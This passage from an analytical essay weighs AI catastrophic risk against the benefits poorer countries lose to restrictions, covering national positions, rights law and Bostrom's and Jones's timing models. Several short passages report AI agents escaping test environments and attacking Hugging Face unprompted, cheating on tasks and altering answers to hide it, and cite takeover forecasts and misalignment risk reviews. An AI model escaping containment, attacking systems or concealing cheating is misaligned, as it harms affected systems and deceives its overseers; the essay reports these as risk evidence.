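Pakistan accepts that AI is dangerous and, in principle, that its development should be limited. Dar said that humans must keep control over limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and what kind are developed, but he objected to leaving that to "a handful of companies or capitals". Pakistan is also a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative. Being a founder gets Pakistan in before the rules are settled, though membership may look odd for a government worried about a few capitals,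 since Beijing is one of them.

Nigeria's tone was very different. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's address, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He compared AI to a knife, which an attacker can use to kill and a surgeon can use to save a life, and he attributed much of the anxiety about AI to the distrust that countries have let grow among themselves, according to Premium Times.

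This is partly right, because part of the fear of AI is the fear of what a rival will do with it, and better relations would reduce that part. But Nigeria's answer deals with misuse and leaves out loss of control, the danger that worries advocates of pacing most. The knife is a poor comparison for that danger because a knife does nothing until somebody picks it up. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so without anyone telling them to, and more trust between Nigeria and the United States would not have prevented it.

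Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also opposed early regulation, but his argument differed from the one in the premises above. He objected to government power in general, saying that government control over innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and he promised limited liability for companies that work with AI agents. An equal vote in a global regulator might well satisfy Pakistan, but giving Argentina one would do little to answer Milei's objection.

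Other leaders want more international rules. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, said that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border, and worried that poorly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere", as IANS reported. A small country may be able to restrain a foreign company only through international rules.

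Some developing countries have also backed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier models. William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed it. The list that the President of the Republic of Finland published at the launch also includes Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye, which are developing countries under some classifications but not others. It includes no countries from Latin America or South Asia and no low-income countries. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 21 countries and the European Commission had backed the appeal by the next day, and it remained open to others.

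These signatures are decent evidence that a government can want AI's benefits and still support controls. South Africa signed and three days later asked for an African stake in the rules, two compatible positions. Kenya signed even though the 2025 American rule would have capped its chip imports. But the appeal is for testing and common standards, so Ruto's signature doesn't show that Kenya would accept a ceiling on training.

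The most complete attempt to combine the two concerns was a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework within a year for managing the risks. He described AI as driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN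 Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. The summit also made the appeal's brief line about access more concrete by proposing that others work together to provide a basic level of computing power, though the proposal did not commit anyone to pay for it. That computing power would probably not let a Caribbean university train a rival to the best American models, but it could let researchers there adapt and test existing models.

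### The legal grounds

The argument's moral premise would be stronger if people had a legal right to the benefits they miss. They would then be owed those benefits, and blocking access would need a justification. Two rights in international law might apply.

The UN General Assembly declared a right to development in 1986. The right entitles every person and all peoples to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. The declaration is not binding, and the United States cast the only vote against it. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which binds nearly all African states, also includes a right to development. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members named the right to development among the rights that digital technology should advance.

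The right to share in scientific progress is older. Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in "scientific advancement and its benefits". The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights made this a treaty obligation for the more than 170 states that have joined. This right fits AI more closely, because it concerns access to what science produces and does not require anyone to show that AI would make a country richer.

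Governments have invoked these rights less than one might expect. Neither right appears by name in the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix collected. In Nigeria's address, Shettima invoked the right to development, but in the section on climate change, where he said that Africa produces less than 4% of greenhouse gas emissions and suffers disproportionately from the consequences. He could have made a similar argument about AI, since African countries have done very little to create the dangers of frontier models. In resolution 78/311, governments recalled the Universal Declaration without naming either right. The right that Jaishankar claimed for India belongs to nations and is closer to sovereignty. It would protect a government's choice of models even if its citizens did not benefit from them.

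Neither right rules out restrictions on safety grounds. Under the Covenant, a state may limit the right to benefit from science only by law, for the general welfare and in a way compatible with the nature of the right. The UN committee that monitors the treaty wrote in 2020 that precaution is appropriate where science might do unacceptable harm to the public. A government could therefore reasonably defend blocking a model after a serious safety test, but not to protect its own companies.

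Enforcement is a bigger weakness. Both rights place duties mainly on a person's own government. They also call for international cooperation, so Kenya could argue that a foreign cap on its chips obstructs development and that other states have a duty to help remove it. But it would have to make that argument to the United States, which voted against the 1986 declaration and signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it.

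## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

Someone can agree with Dar that gatekeeping is unjust, and accept that a restrictive regime would lead to deaths, yet still think that governments should put catastrophic risk first. In the strictest version of this view, no benefit, however large, justifies any increase in the risk. In milder versions, governments may weigh the benefits once the risk is low enough. The arguments for putting catastrophic risk first concern how permanent a catastrophe would be and who would suffer from it, including people not yet born.

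### Late benefits and final losses

If a restriction delays a useful medical model by two years, doctors start using it two years late. If AI kills everyone, the benefits never arrive, and no government is left to correct the mistake. A permanent loss of human control could be almost as final, even if many people survived it. As long as nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be, this difference is a reason to risk restricting AI too much rather than too little. People can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, and they may learn more about the danger in the meantime.

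But a benefit that reaches a country late doesn't help the people who died during the delay. In the imagined district where a restriction kept out a tuberculosis model for a year, the model would have saved 100 of the patients who died in that time.

This objection is correct, and a delay can't be treated as a mere inconvenience. Extinction would still be worse, because it would also kill the patients who would have survived a delay, along with everyone who might have learned from the mistake. Someone who cares about people alive today therefore has to compare a smaller, more certain loss of life with a larger, less certain one.

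The argument from irreversibility is strongest for extinction and permanent loss of control, and weaker for catastrophes that people could recover from. After a pandemic that killed 100 million people, for example, the survivors could rebuild and would probably be more careful.

Exclusion can become permanent as well. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador and a co-chair of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, said in July that developing countries worry that AI is moving so fast they may never catch up, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). A restriction that held back only those countries could make that more likely. Governments also sometimes keep rules long after the reason for them has gone, so a promise to lift a restriction later is only as reliable as the procedure for lifting it.

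### Shared danger, unequal protection

An AI company in California can endanger people in Malawi without selling anything there. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September, Bengio told members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone". Kenya could ban a dangerous model, but a criminal abroad could still use it to attack Kenyan banks, and a virus designed with its help would cross the border anyway. Tammsaar pointed out that frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China. The rest of the world therefore faces a danger that it did little to create and can't regulate alone.

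Countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most from a disaster that fell short of extinction. In the covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses, and a year after vaccination began, fewer than one in ten Africans were fully vaccinated. Poorer countries also tend to have fewer specialists who can restore a hospital or power company after a cyberattack. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, told the Security Council that it could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences, but he also warned against over-regulation, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

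Even good defences can't help in a catastrophe that kills everyone. Where defences can help, AI may be one of them, because a country may need a good model to find the holes in its software before attackers do. The fact that all countries are exposed to catastrophic risk is therefore a strong argument for limiting what companies build, but a poor one for refusing defensive tools to the countries that need them most.

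People who expect little from AI have less reason to accept its risks. Suppose faster progress would give a woman in California two extra years of healthy life, but a woman in Niger only two extra months, because her clinic has no electricity. Both could otherwise expect to live another 40 years. A 1% chance of extinction in the near future would shorten each woman's life by an average of 1% of 40 years, or almost five months. The gamble is therefore worth taking for the Californian but not for the Nigerien.

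The comparison could easily be reversed, since a woman who has never seen a doctor might gain far more from a medical AI than a woman who already has a good doctor. The argument depends on the gains being unequal, which most experts in the UN's 2024 survey expected for at least the first few years. If governments made sure the benefits reached Niger, people there would have more reason to accept some risk, and would lose more from a restriction.

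### Future generations and "Astronomical Waste"

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of all people with a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between these two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and humanity might then continue for a very long time. A war that killed everyone would also prevent all those later lives.

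Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, applied this idea to technological delay in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". The paper begins with what looks like an argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and an advanced civilisation might support 10<sup>10</sup> people around each, or 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. If each person lived for about a century, every second of delay in settling these stars would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If the civilisation ran simulated minds on computers instead, Bostrom put the loss at about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second.

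Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put preventing extinction ahead of speeding up technology, because a delay removes only a small part of a very long future, while extinction removes all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

Let T be the number of years the future would last, p the cut in the probability of extinction, and d the delay in years. If every year is equally valuable, the cut gains p × T years on average and the delay loses about d years, so the cut outweighs the delay whenever p × T is greater than d. If the future would last a billion years, a cut of one percentage point gains 1% of that, or 10 million years. This matches Bostrom's claim that such a cut would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

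The enormous population figures don't affect this calculation, because they increase the losses from delay and from extinction in the same proportion. Even if humanity would otherwise last just 10,000 years rather than a billion, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth a century of delay.

Bostrom advised minimising existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A slowdown in the United States could raise that risk if it allowed a less careful developer elsewhere to take the lead, in which case Bostrom's reasoning would count against the slowdown.

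His conclusion also depends on caring about people who will never exist if humanity dies out. The same paper considers a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people already alive. Bostrom put the loss at an average of 40 years for each of the six billion people then living. If those people had no real chance of living to see a much better future, he thought preventing extinction would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern", comparable to fighting poverty and disease. If technology might extend their lives enormously, they would have a strong reason to want it soon as well as safely. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom used numerical models to examine the person-affecting view again.

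In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the other main assumption, that the future will be very long. People who want to put existential risk first often believe the risk is high, but Thorstad argues that, across a range of assumptions, this pessimism makes reducing the risk *less* valuable. If the risk is high this century and stays high, humanity will probably die out fairly soon anyway, so surviving this century gains less than it seems to.

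A simple case shows how this works. With a 20% risk of extinction in every century, humanity can expect to last five centuries on average, counting the one in which it dies out. Someone who cuts this century's risk by one percentage point, without changing the later ones, gains 1% of 500 years, or five years. Here is the same calculation under other assumptions:

| Assumption about the future | Its length in the calculation | What a one-point cut now is worth |
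|---|---|---|
| It lasts a billion years | 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| The risk is 20% this century and 0.001% in each later century | about 10 million years | about 100,000 years |
| The risk is 1% in every century | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| The risk is 20% in every century | 500 years | 5 years |

The assumption in the second row, that the risk is high now but will soon become very low, is called the time of perils. Thorstad thinks it is the best way to defend the astronomical figures, but that it lacks good support. People who worry mainly about AI may have somewhat better grounds for it than others do. They can hope that learning to control superintelligent AI reliably would remove one large danger for good, and that such an AI might help with the others. But nobody has built this technology, and a safe system in one century doesn't guarantee that nobody will build an unsafe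 one in the next.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that, to accept Thorstad's conclusion, a person would have to be almost certain that the risk will never fall to nearly zero. Even a 1% chance of the future in the second row would add about 1,000 years to the value of the cut. The arithmetic is right, but the reply's conclusion depends on a scenario that is probably false, and many people reasonably distrust such arguments.

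Thorstad's objection seriously weakens the claim that existential risk outweighs everything else, but it weakens the case for a short delay much less. In a year without new frontier models, people would lose only what those models would have added, not everything civilisation provides. Unless AI would make life several times better almost at once, a delay of one or two years would be worthwhile even if it gained only five more years of civilisation.

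### Absolute priority, thresholds and ordinary precaution

People who put catastrophe first can mean quite different things by it:

- **Absolute priority:** any reduction in catastrophic risk, however small, outweighs any amount of ordinary benefit.
- **A threshold:** lost benefits don't count while the risk is above a fixed level, and count in full below it.
- **Ordinary precaution:** lost benefits always count, but an uncertain and terrible danger gets some extra weight.

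Suppose that a restriction would halve the risk of extinction and delay AI's benefits by a year, and that the threshold is 0.1%. The rules then give these answers:

| Rule | Risk of 10% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Threshold of 0.1% | Restrict | Restrict | Weigh the lost benefits as usual |
| Ordinary precaution | Restrict, unless the delay is extraordinarily costly | Probably restrict, but look hard for a cheaper way | Probably don't delay; use cheap safeguards such as testing |

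Ordinary precaution compares the lives saved by reducing the risk with the lives lost to delay. With about eight billion people alive, halving a 10% risk prevents 400 million deaths on average. Halving a 1% risk prevents 40 million, and halving a 0.01% risk prevents 400,000. A year's delay would have to cause more than 400 million deaths to outweigh halving the 10% risk, and that is more than six times the roughly 60 million people who die each year from all causes. But delaying a good medical technology could conceivably cause more than 400,000 deaths. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for restriction at all three levels of risk.

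The calculation uses the *reduction* in risk, not the risk itself. A 10% risk is a poor reason for a restriction that would leave the risk at 10%. The same applies to absolute priority and threshold rules, since neither gives anyone a reason to accept a loss that doesn't reduce the risk.

Absolute priority is hard to defend when the risk is 0.01%, and the rule would still apply at one in a billion. The risk from AI will never be exactly zero, so a government that followed the rule would consider tuberculosis patients only when choosing between two equally safe policies. Bostrom derived his maxim, which sounds like absolute priority, from an estimate of what is at stake. Someone who estimates a shorter future, or cares mainly about people alive today, can use the same method and reach a different answer.

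A threshold avoids this extreme, and safety regulators already use similar ones. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, as generally intolerable when an industry imposes it on the public. Below that level, the regulator considers what further safety would cost. By this standard, a 0.1% threshold looks lenient for a danger that could kill everybody.

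But any threshold creates an odd jump. If the threshold were 0.1%, a million lost lives would count for nothing at a risk of 0.11% and in full at 0.09%. The period also matters a lot, because a risk of 1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade, and a risk of 0.01% a year to about 0.1%. A government that set a threshold would therefore need to say whether it applied per year or in total.

In its strong form, the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects this form because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. A government that restricts AI may leave patients without a treatment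 or drive developers to work in secret, so the strong principle would require it to prove that its restriction was safe.

This is a good objection to anyone who demands proof of safety from AI companies but not from the people who want to stop them. It doesn't show that the two kinds of risk deserve equal weight. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent "a small chance of complete disaster", much as countries do against terrorism. He objects to being cautious about everything at once, which someone who singles out catastrophe isn't doing.

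Even among catastrophic risks, a restriction on AI could lower one and raise another, since AI might help scientists make a vaccine in time to stop a terrible pandemic. Someone who gives catastrophic risk absolute priority would then have to estimate both. Ordinary precaution handles this best because it was never meant to replace comparing the dangers.

### How high the risk is now

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, has given some of the most alarming recent estimates. He used to lead AI safety at a US government institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he gives these estimates in a personal capacity. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). If development continues as fast as possible, he considers a takeover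 "something like a coin flip".

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own decide what happens on Earth, and that people are as unable to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but some or even most might survive. His estimate is therefore not the probability of extinction, though a takeover would fit the definition of catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control.

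Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that he thinks the risk of an AI takeover in the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%. If nobody slows down, he sees about a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence within that year. He thinks people would quite likely lose control at some point during such rapid progress. A careful company might want to stop then, but its security is too weak to keep others from stealing the model while it waits. Companies and governments may also fail to notice the danger in time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms "right now".

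These numbers are one well-informed person's judgement. Nobody can check them against a record of past takeovers, and they depend heavily on how soon superintelligence arrives. Christiano also expects the risk to remain "exceptionally high" even if governments act forcefully to slow AI development. A restriction might therefore remove only part of the danger, though even a small part of a roughly 50% risk would be a large reduction.

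Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", but gave no probability. He based this on the recent cases of AI agents breaking out and attacking other systems, and added that the agents had cheated on their tasks and changed their answers to hide it. Many people suspected that the companies' own warnings were a marketing stunt, and he replied that many independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. According to Global Issues, he had said in July that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The incidents show that companies sometimes fail to control their agents, and the lack of a guarantee is a good reason for precaution, but neither establishes whether the risk is 10% or 0.01%.

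The heads of the leading AI companies are also worried. At the same Council meeting, Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Sam Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

Assessments of existing models are less alarming. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Misalignment here means that models might pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from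 the company's July models was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly light. Its three authors relied on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

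METR's judgement is compatible with Christiano's, because METR was assessing models that existed in July and he was forecasting what companies might build next. If today's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, their safety is weak evidence about more capable ones. This is a better reason to limit new frontier models than to take away the models people already use. The word "low" also makes a threshold hard to apply, because it could mean 1% to one reader and 0.01% to another. A government with a threshold of 0.1% would restrict AI in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

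## The case for weighing lost lives and income against the risk

Ordinary precaution works only if someone can compare the lives a restriction would save with the lives and income it would cost. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* goes further and rejects the idea that AI needs a moral framework separate from the tools people use to judge policies on housing or medicine.

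Several researchers have built models that weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and their results differ widely. In one model, launching a superintelligent AI raises average life expectancy even if the AI has a 96% chance of killing everyone. In another, a 2% annual risk of extinction is enough to justify never using AI. Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about how much AI would benefit people, not about how dangerous it is.

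### A gamble for people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks, from a person-affecting view, when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything. Bostrom thinks launching it would be closer to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than to Russian roulette. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day.

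His simplest model has two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everybody's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 1 in 1,400. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever

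x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This 97% is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which AI's expected benefits equal its expected losses. Bostrom does not present it as an acceptable risk. When a reader of his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong took it that way, he replied that the model shows only when launching superintelligence raises life expectancy. The model leaves out, among other things, how the extra years are spread among people. Bostrom also writes that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

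The break-even risk depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, that risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The model also compares having superintelligence with never having it, whereas a restriction usually only delays AI. Someone who would accept a 90% risk if the only alternative were never to have superintelligence should still prefer to wait a year if waiting would cut the risk to 50%.

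### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but in the meantime people keep dying, and they miss the launch. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m<sub>1</sub> the rate after it (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom's solution amounts to waiting until the risk has come down to

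(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r).

If safety research achieves nothing, r is zero and the formula gives 97% again. The faster the research goes, the lower the risk at which people should stop waiting. These are the stopping points that follow from the formula, with the delays Bostrom calculated:

| Risk falls each year by | Stop waiting at a risk of | Delay if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
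|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. People don't need to wait long if research is very fast, and they gain little by waiting if it is very slow.

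Bostrom makes the model more realistic in three steps. He first discounts future years by 3% a year, because many people care less about the distant future. He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. Finally, he assumes each extra year is worth a bit less than the one before, since ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. The table shows the effect of each step when the risk falls by 10% a year. The break-even risks follow from his formulas and apply to the choice between launching now and never launching.

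| What the model counts | Break-even risk | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all equal | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With later years discounted | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With life twice as good as well | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| With extra years worth less and less as well | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Even a modest discount rate more than halves the 97% figure. The delays change less, though, and the risk remaining at launch is still very high. In the last version, people who start with a risk of 20% launch once it falls to about 18%, and people who start with 50% launch at about 21%.

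These delays look too short because the model assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but among 8.2 billion people it would mean 205 million deaths a year, while the actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day). Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would miss their chance at a longer life because of a short delay than the model implies. Using the actual death rate of about 0.8% lowers the stopping point for a risk that falls by 10% a year from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is then roughly ten years instead of eight months.

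### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not progress steadily. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the finished system, because they can then test it and use it in their work, and to slow down later as they run out of easy problems. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

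If such a system existed today, the best pause before launching it would be 3.6 months at an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80%. Each pause ends exactly when one of the assumed phases ends, so these lengths mostly reflect the schedule Bostrom chose. Nobody has evidence for a particular schedule.

If a month of safety work achieves the most just after the system is built, people should want to reach that stage soon and pause there, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally be five years away, the risk is 20%, and it falls by 10% a year until then. If people could speed up development as much as they liked, the best plan in the model would be to build the system immediately, study it for 1.3 years and then launch it.

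On this reasoning, the timing of a restriction matters at least as much as its length. A low ceiling on training computation would slow development at the stage where delay helps least, while testing before release would come close to the stage where delay helps most. Amodei had a similar reason for not wanting a pause in 2023.

But pausing before launch is only safe if the finished system can't escape or be stolen. In Bostrom's models, the danger begins at launch, so people can study a finished superintelligence for a year without any risk from it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had already broken out of their test environments, and Christiano thinks that companies couldn't keep others from stealing a dangerous model while they waited. If he is right, much of the risk would come before the pause, and the case for slowing down earlier would be stronger.

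Bostrom also considers the case where people don't know how high the risk is but can test the system. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a date in advance. Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, although not always by making the launch safer. In one scenario, the average wait rose from 3.9 to 5.1 years and the average risk fell from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, the wait shortened by two years and the risk rose slightly, because people no longer waited for systems that were probably safe enough. This is a decent argument for rules that depend on test results rather than a fixed-length moratorium, as long as governments and companies act on the results.

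A real pause could also go wrong in ways the models ignore. Bostrom lists more than a dozen, including these:

- It comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Work moves to less careful countries, or into military programs that the rules exempt.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so progress is dangerously sudden when the pause ends.
- A temporary ban becomes permanent.

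A LessWrong reader objected that most of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail, which is no argument against one that succeeds. That is true, but a government can't know in advance that its pause will succeed. It has to choose a particular pause and guess how well other countries will comply. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these failures, so his list is a reason to design a pause carefully but doesn't show that pausing is a bad idea.

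### Who would get the extra years

People would want different launch dates, which averages hide. An 85-year-old may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy teenager probably will. Someone who is poor or in constant pain has less to lose and more to gain from a risky early launch. Bostrom concludes that the best launch date moves earlier if governments give extra weight to the worst off, as many moral theories recommend.

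Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average, because the difference in life expectancy is larger than the difference in age. On his view, the world's poor therefore have a particular interest in speed, much as Nigeria's government suggested.

Bostrom considers the view, held by some people, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On that view, an early launch could deprive the young of something important that the old have already had, so the best delay would be considerably longer. He rejects the view, arguing that people think 70 years are enough only because old age is currently so often painful and lonely.

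The argument about the worst off also requires that they receive the benefits. A LessWrong reader asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got the long lives. The gain would then average about four hours per living person, and the break-even risk would be roughly 1 in 80,000.

**Illustration: a person who gets only part of the benefit.** Success adds 1,360 years to the 40 that the average person has left. Suppose someone receives only a share s of those years. The break-even risk for that person is

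1 − 40 / (40 + 1,360s).

| Share of the extra years (s) | Extra years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (1) | 1,360 | 97% |
| A tenth (0.1) | 136 | 77% |
| A hundredth (0.01) | 13.6 | 25% |
| A thousandth (0.001) | 1.4 | 3% |

The shares are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Someone in Niger who expects to gain 16 more months of life should refuse a 10% risk that someone in California who expects to gain centuries might accept, unless governments ensured that more of the benefits reached Niger.

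### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Bostrom counts years of life. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones also counts income, which can change the answer completely. Jones began with a rough calculation whose result surprised him, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. People can switch it off at any time, which stops both the growth and the risk but lets them keep what they have gained. Jones asks how many years they should leave it on.

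He values a year of an average American's life at about six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, while the growth is worth 10%, so people should switch the AI on. If the risk were 2% a year, the loss would be 12%, and they should never start.

As people get richer, they have more to lose and need the next dollar less. With a 1% risk, they should stop when a year of life has become worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value:

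| When income doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 | 55 times the start | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times the start | 4% |
| An eighth as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times the start | 2% |

All three rows are within the range that economists use, and the technology and its danger are the same in each. In the first row, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become extremely rich. In the other two, they stop after a few years because a second car or a bigger house isn't worth the risk of dying.

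The same reasoning gives poorer people grounds to accept more risk for growth. Suppose that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much when income doubles, and take someone who consumes a quarter of what an average American does. That person should want to use AI for about 18 years instead of 4.5, with a total risk of about 17%, provided that the 10% growth really reaches them. So a Kenyan and an American could agree on every fact about AI and still reasonably disagree about when to stop. (The formula breaks down for the very poor. Below about a seventh of American consumption, it gives life a negative value, which is a fault in the formula.)

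Jones's second model lets AI affect health as well as wealth, and people either take or refuse a one-time risk. If AI brings only wealth, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of just 7% in the second row above and 3% in the third. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to between 25% and 30% in both cases. This is because a tenth car is worth much less than the first, but a person's eightieth year may be worth about as much as the fortieth. The declining value of money hardly matters when people are weighing lives saved against lives at risk.

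This makes health more important than economic growth when estimating the benefits lost to a restriction. A forecast that AI will double world output is a fairly weak reason to accept a risk of extinction, at least for people who are already comfortable. Good evidence that AI will sharply reduce deaths would be a much stronger reason.

Unlike Bostrom, Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Tom Houlden added it in *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's work. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had kept the model from finding the best pause in some cases, and that the corrected version favors pausing where the original did not. LessWrong readers also found an error in Bostrom's tables, which list a best delay of about 31 years as 14. Such mistakes are normal and don't discredit the models, but they are a good reason not to base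 a treaty on one model's exact output.

### Learning before adopting

Waiting can also help people learn how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study this benefit in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, focusing on misuse and the damage it does across the economy, not extinction. In their model, industries can switch to a more productive technology whose harms are uncertain, and society learns about the harms over time.

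They find that adoption should be gradual and usually speed up over time. People should start cautiously while they know little, then expand faster if the technology turns out to be safe. They also find that a technology that improves faster may need to be adopted more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more powerful system would then do more harm if things went wrong, so it is more valuable to learn whether it is safe before adopting it widely.

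In Jones's simpler model, by contrast, faster growth justifies a higher yearly risk. People should refuse a 2% risk in return for 10% growth, but accept it in return for 20%. They won't necessarily use AI for longer, since they also get rich sooner. The results differ because Jones keeps the yearly risk fixed however powerful AI becomes. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption seems closer to the truth for frontier models, since the same abilities that make a model useful to a biologist or a programmer also make it more dangerous.

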